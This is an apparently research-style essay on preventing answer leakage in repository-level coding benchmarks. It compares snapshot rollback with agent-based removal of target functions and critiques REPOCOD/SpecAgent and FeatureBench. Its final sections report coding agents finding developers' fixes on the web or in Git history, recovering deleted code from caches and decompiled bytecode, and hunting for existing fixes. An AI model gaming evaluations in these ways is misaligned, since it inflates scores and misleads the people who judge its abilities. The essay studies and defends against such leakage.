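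A benchmark can also restore one old snapshot for many tasks, as *A Time-Consistent Benchmark for Repository-Level Software Engineering Evaluation* does. In its worked example, a later pull request fixes a crash that occurs when a dataset has no metadata. An agent can attempt this fix because the snapshot already contains the component that loads datasets. If developers had added that component between the snapshot and the fix, the agent would have had nothing to repair. Using a single early snapshot prevents leakage and saves work, but the longer the evaluation period, the more legitimate context the snapshot omits.

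*EvoClaw* describes a benchmark in which agents work through a series of linked development goals in order. An automated pipeline reconstructs these goals from a project's commit log. This is closer to how a project grows than separate pull requests are.

The table compares what each of the other benchmarks takes from the past.

| Benchmark | What the model writes | Code it starts from | How answers are scored | What is rolled back |
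|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvo | one function | the commit before the pull request | the pull request's tests | context and tests |
| Long Code Arena (completion) | one line | the commit before the new file, plus the file up to that line | exact match | context only |
| FEA-Bench | a feature | the commit before the pull request | the pull request's tests | context and tests |
| Doc2Feat-Bench | a feature | the commit before the pull request, plus the new documentation | the pull request's tests | context and tests |
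| SWE-Bench++ | a fix or a feature | the commit before the pull request | the pull request's tests | context and tests |
| A Time-Consistent Benchmark | a later change | one snapshot from before all the tasks | comparison with the real change | context only |
| FeatureBench | a feature | the finished project without the feature | the finished project's tests | neither |

### What the model may remember

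Rollback does not prevent training contamination. HumanEvo's code predates 2023, so models released in 2026 were probably trained on later versions of the same projects. They may have memorized both the target functions and the later code that rollback removed, so their scores could be too high even though the context contains no later code.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ComplexCodeEval*, tried to measure how models' memory of their training data affects their scores. They collected 11,081 Python and Java functions and used Git to record when developers created each file and last changed each function. They compared models on samples from files created before January 2023 and after mid-September 2023, by which time the training data of all the tested models had ended. The models' average score for similarity to the original function, out of 100, was higher on the older code by 3.10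 points in Python and 1.22 points in Java.

DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B reproduced 2.38% of the older Python functions exactly and none of the newer ones. This is weak evidence of memorisation, because each sample contained only 84 to 100 functions, so the difference is only about two functions. The older functions may also have been easier.

ComplexCodeEval's dates help guard against memorized solutions, but they don't prevent leakage, because the model can still receive the rest of the target's finished file. A builder can address both problems by choosing pull requests merged after a model's training cutoff and restoring the code from before each one. Such a collection soon goes out of date as new models are released. Feng and colleagues planned to update ComplexCodeEval every six months, but a benchmark that runs code would also need new working environments each time. Jiang and colleagues use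 only pull requests from before 15 August 2024, so they take the more limited precaution of hiding pull request numbers and web links in the documentation that might prompt a model to recall the original solution or look it up.

An environment that a model can explore must not contain later version history. Epoch AI states that it removes all history after each task's original issue.

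## Preventing leakage by removing references

For some functions, no usable earlier version of the project exists. A benchmark builder can instead keep the finished repository and delete the target function along with every trace of it. This method, called reference removal, avoids the work of getting old versions to run, but it is hard to decide what counts as a trace and what to put in its place.

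### Filtering the search results

The easiest measures leave the repository unchanged and restrict what the retriever can return. For example, a benchmark builder can exclude test directories. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Scientific Code Understanding* (2026) describes a search system that reduces noise by dropping chunks from parts of a project named `test`, `tests`, `unit_test` or `unit_tests`, unless the user asks about tests.

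Even this simple filter is worth having, because visible tests can leak a lot. When Zhou and colleagues gave coding agents the scoring tests for 30 of FeatureBench's tasks, the share solved rose from 10.0% to 60.0% with Gemini 3 Pro and from 20.0% to 63.3% with GPT-5.1-Codex. Those agents could presumably run the tests as well as read them, so a test that only appears in a prompt should help less.

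A filter based on directory names misses tests stored beside the source code, worked examples inside docstrings, and ordinary callers such as seaborn's `_get_palette`. It also removes some legitimate context, because older tests show how to set up the project's objects. REPOCOD already records which tests break when each target breaks, so a benchmark builder could exclude only those tests.

"Excluding tests" can also mean only leaving them out of the answer key. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) does this in comparing ways to find the files that a code change edited, but its search still covers test files. The exclusion affected the results, while the choice of snapshot did not. In a function-completion benchmark, such a rule would not prevent leakage, because the retriever could still put a test in the prompt.

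Another filter drops every chunk that contains the target's name. This removes most callers and tests, along with nearby clues. In the `save` example, dropping the chunk with `save(y)` also drops the comment and the print statement. But the filter misses tests that call the target through another function, and later code that only resembles the target, such as Django's `register_instance_lookup`.

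How much code this filter hides depends on the function's name and how the retriever divides files into chunks. Filtering on `fit` would hide a large part of scikit-learn. If the chunks are non-overlapping 50-line blocks, a single call hides 50 lines. RepoCoder's windows overlap and start every ten lines, so only a block of ten disappears completely and most of the surrounding lines survive in other windows. Those windows may include the lines just after the call, which use its result.

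Neither filter stops an agent from opening files itself, and neither affects code from the target's own file that goes straight into the prompt. To prevent those leaks, the builder has to edit the repository.

### Removing the function with an agent

Ma and colleagues edited REPOCOD's repositories because SpecAgent explores them with shell commands. For each target function, they wanted a plausible version of the project from before the function existed. Their procedure has five steps:

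1. Tree-sitter, a parsing tool, goes through every Python file and lists the target's definition and its possible call sites, including calls to methods.
2. A language-model agent receives this list and edits the repository. It deletes the function, its calls and any imports that nothing else needs. If a call is a statement of its own, the agent deletes the statement. If the call is part of a condition or a larger expression, the agent rewrites the surrounding code.
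3. Tree-sitter checks the syntax of the edited files.
4. A second agent, which can't edit anything, searches the result for leftovers and scores it from 0 to 5.
5. If the score is below 4, the first agent tries again, and the loop repeats until the score is at least 4.

A score of 5 means the definition is gone and no suspicious calls remain. A 4 allows calls that share the target's name but clearly belong to something else, such as another class's `fit`. A 3 means some of the remaining calls may refer to the target.

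Ma and colleagues want to remove every clue to what the function did, including comments and print statements, but they instruct the first agent to preserve comments and docstrings outside the removed code. An agent that followed this instruction literally would leave the comment about saving to disk in `run`.

The list of files to edit also contains only Python files. In a copy of `palettes.py` on the package-hosting service Gemfury, the docstring of `color_palette` takes its examples from a separate file, `color_palette.rst`. The list would omit that file, but the agent could still find it with a shell command.

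The scoring also has weaknesses. Ma and colleagues say the second agent checks whether the repository still works, but its printed instructions cover only leftover definitions and calls. No step in the loop runs the project's tests. All their agents run on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the scorer may miss the same things as the editing agent.

Repeating the loop until a repository passes also makes a flawed repository more likely to pass. Suppose a flaw survives every edit and the scorer misses it one time in five. If the rounds are independent, the repository has a $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%, chance of passing within five rounds.

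### What replaced `color_palette`

Ma and colleagues illustrate the result with seaborn. After deleting `color_palette` from `palettes.py`, the agent had to remove the six calls to it in `axisgrid.py`. It replaced the call for "husl" colours with a direct call to another seaborn function, `husl_palette`, and the other five with calls to a new helper it wrote, `_process_palette`.

The table lists the opening lines of the deleted function and what happened to them in the helper. The first four lines handle a call that doesn't specify a palette, and the next four handle a list of colours.

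| Line in the deleted `color_palette` | In the new `_process_palette` |
|---|---|
| `if palette is None:` | identical |
| `palette = get_color_cycle()` | identical |
| `if n_colors is None:` | identical |
| `n_colors = len(palette)` | identical |
| `elif not isinstance(palette, str):` | identical |
| `palette = palette` | absent |
| `if n_colors is None:` | identical |
| `n_colors = len(palette)` | identical |

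Seven of the eight lines reappear, and the missing line has no effect. The helper also keeps the names and default values of the first two inputs, and drops only `desat` and `as_cmap`, which none of the six calls uses.

A small detail suggests that the agent copied these lines instead of working them out from the calls. Other code in `axisgrid.py` fetches the current colours with `utils.get_color_cycle()`, but the helper calls `get_color_cycle()` without the `utils.` prefix, as the deleted function did in `palettes.py`.

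The copying probably goes further, although Ma and colleagues abbreviate both functions, so the rest of the helper isn't visible. The edited `axisgrid.py` imports `cycle` and `SEABORN_PALETTES`, which the printed original doesn't import and no other printed code in the file uses. The deleted function used `cycle` to repeat colours, and the Gemfury copy shows that it checked named palettes against `SEABORN_PALETTES`.

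Ma and colleagues write that the helper keeps the file working while "preventing any information leakage". In this task, though, the cleaned repository seems to reveal more than the original snapshot. The original `axisgrid.py` contained calls to the function, which mainly show its inputs. The cleaned file has five of those calls under a new name, plus part of the missing function body. This is more than future context leakage, because the benchmark has failed to withhold the answer.

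It is unclear how much this would help a model. The docstring already explains what happens when the caller doesn't specify a palette, and the two visible branches alone are not enough to pass the tests. An agent would also have to find the helper, although a search for "palette" would return it.

The scoring agent could easily miss the copy. It receives the target's name and file path but not the original code, and it is told to check whether the definition is still in `palettes.py` and to look for calls to `color_palette`. The helper has a different name and is in a different file, so this repository could score a 5 under the printed criteria. A short script that compared the deleted lines with the added ones would have flagged the copy.

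### If callers have to keep working

A more careful agent would have faced the same difficulty. `_get_palette` has to return colours, which `color_palette` used to supply. Other code now has to supply them, and the most reliable way to preserve the behaviour is to copy `color_palette`.

If the agent had simply deleted the calls, `_get_palette` would contain branches that distinguish between kinds of palette and then do nothing. Ma and colleagues warn that an agent can infer a missing function's role from such gaps. A placeholder that raises an error would make the gap even more obvious. Deleting `_get_palette` as well would move the problem to the code that calls it, and repeating this up the call chain could remove much of the file.

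Before `color_palette` existed, `_get_palette` may have used another function or may not have existed yet. The finished snapshot does not show which, so the agent has to invent an earlier version of the code.

The conflict is much milder when no other code needs the function's result. Deleting `save(y)` along with its comment and print statement leaves `run` working. References to a library function are also easy to remove if only tests and outside users call it, because the builder can delete the tests. References are hardest to remove for functions that much of the project relies on, and these functions may also have the most callers that could reveal them.

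Zhou and colleagues avoid part of the problem in FeatureBench, because their script extracts a feature's code without rewriting callers. It then checks the result by running tests:

- A sample of other features' tests must still pass.
- The feature's own tests must mostly fail. In a sample configuration, the threshold is a pass rate of 30%.
- After the script restores the extracted code, all the tests must pass.

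These checks give evidence that the remaining project works. They would not detect a copy of the feature under another name, because the feature's tests use the original name and would fail whether or not a copy remained. But the script is less likely to create such a copy, because it extracts existing code and writes no new helpers. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining code still gives an agent "contextual clues about expected behavior".

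### Traces that a search for references misses

Ma and colleagues instruct the removal agent to preserve other functions. This protects near-copies of the target that were written later, such as `register_instance_lookup`, and helpers that only the target used, such as seaborn's `_parse_cubehelix_args`. The agent has no dates for the code, so it can't tell which of these functions are legitimate context.

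Automatically generated files can also preserve a deleted function. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from the code-editor company Cursor, describes training tasks in which an agent removes a feature from a working project and a model must rebuild it. Cursor found that its model had recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover Python type-checker cache. In another task, the model decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct the interface of an outside library. Searching the source files would reveal neither trace. A benchmark builder can avoid many such leaks by copying only files tracked in Git and deleting all caches.

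Ma and colleagues also tell SpecAgent's two agents that a function has been removed. They ask the agent that predicts new code for "a missing function" and label the file's contents "after function removal". In real use nothing is missing, and the developer may be about to fix a bug instead of adding a function. An agent that knows about the removal can look for gaps, so empty branches and unused helpers become more useful as clues. Asking which functions a developer might add next would avoid this hint.

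### What one example says about 980 tasks

Ma and colleagues say they applied the scoring loop to every target function, so the seaborn repository presumably scored at least 4. This example is therefore strong evidence that the loop can accept a repository containing part of the answer, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Ma and colleagues picked it to illustrate their method, not at random. Even if they had picked it at random, one flawed repository in a sample of one would be consistent with a rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%, at 95% confidence. `color_palette` may also be harder to remove than a typical target because other code depends on it.

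Copied code raises SpecAgent's clean scores, and the loss of legitimate context lowers them. Both errors may be present, so the scores could be too high or too low.

Comparing 60 randomly chosen repositories with their originals would narrow this down. If none contained copied code, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all the edited repositories do. However, the edited repositories do not appear to be public, and no later study appears to have examined them. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that these repositories do not come from real project histories and that performance in real use may differ.

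### Comparison with rollback

Rollback and reference removal fail in different places.

| | Rollback | Reference removal |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | a version that really existed | an invented version |
| Main cost | a working environment for each old version | model runs and checks for each task |
| Coverage | functions with a usable earlier version and suitable tests | in principle, any function in the snapshot |
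| Later code that resembles the target | absent | present |
| Code that developers have since deleted | present | absent |
| Callers written before the target | present | absent |
| Helpers from the target's own commit | absent | present |
| Likely remaining leaks | later code, if the restored version is too recent | overlooked traces and copied behaviour |

The difference in coverage is large. Zheng and colleagues could turn only a small fraction of their pull requests into tasks, although many dropped out for reasons unrelated to age. They left out the oldest pull requests because early versions of many projects were hard to install, and they identified the required libraries for each remaining version by hand. Ma and colleagues could use all 980 REPOCOD tasks in their existing environments.

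Whichever method the builder uses, an agent may still find the finished code elsewhere. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports an audit of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real projects. An auditing model judged that the agent had found the developers' fix on the public web in 57% of the runs and in the project's Git history in 9%. When Jain removed the history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

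Some of that drop may come from losing legitimate online documentation. But the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, so precautions that were adequate for one model may not be enough for its successors. SWE-bench has since removed later history from its environments.

The installed software can also give the agent a clue. In a task based on a 2019 bug in the program jq, the agent could not reproduce the bug because the environment contained a newer version of jq. It concluded that someone had already fixed the bug and went looking for the fix. Jain still allows agents to download packages, and a package registry could hold later releases of the project under test. Zhou and colleagues search their agents' logs for attempts to read the source code of installed packages.

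Rollback could also be used to check reference removal. A researcher could take the latest versions of HumanEvo's projects, have an agent remove each target and its references, and compare the result with the real earlier version. This would show which later code the agent missed and which legitimate context it deleted. Running the same model on both versions would show how much these errors change the score. No published study appears to have done this, so for functions without a usable earlier version, there is still no measure of how closely an edited repository resembles the real one.
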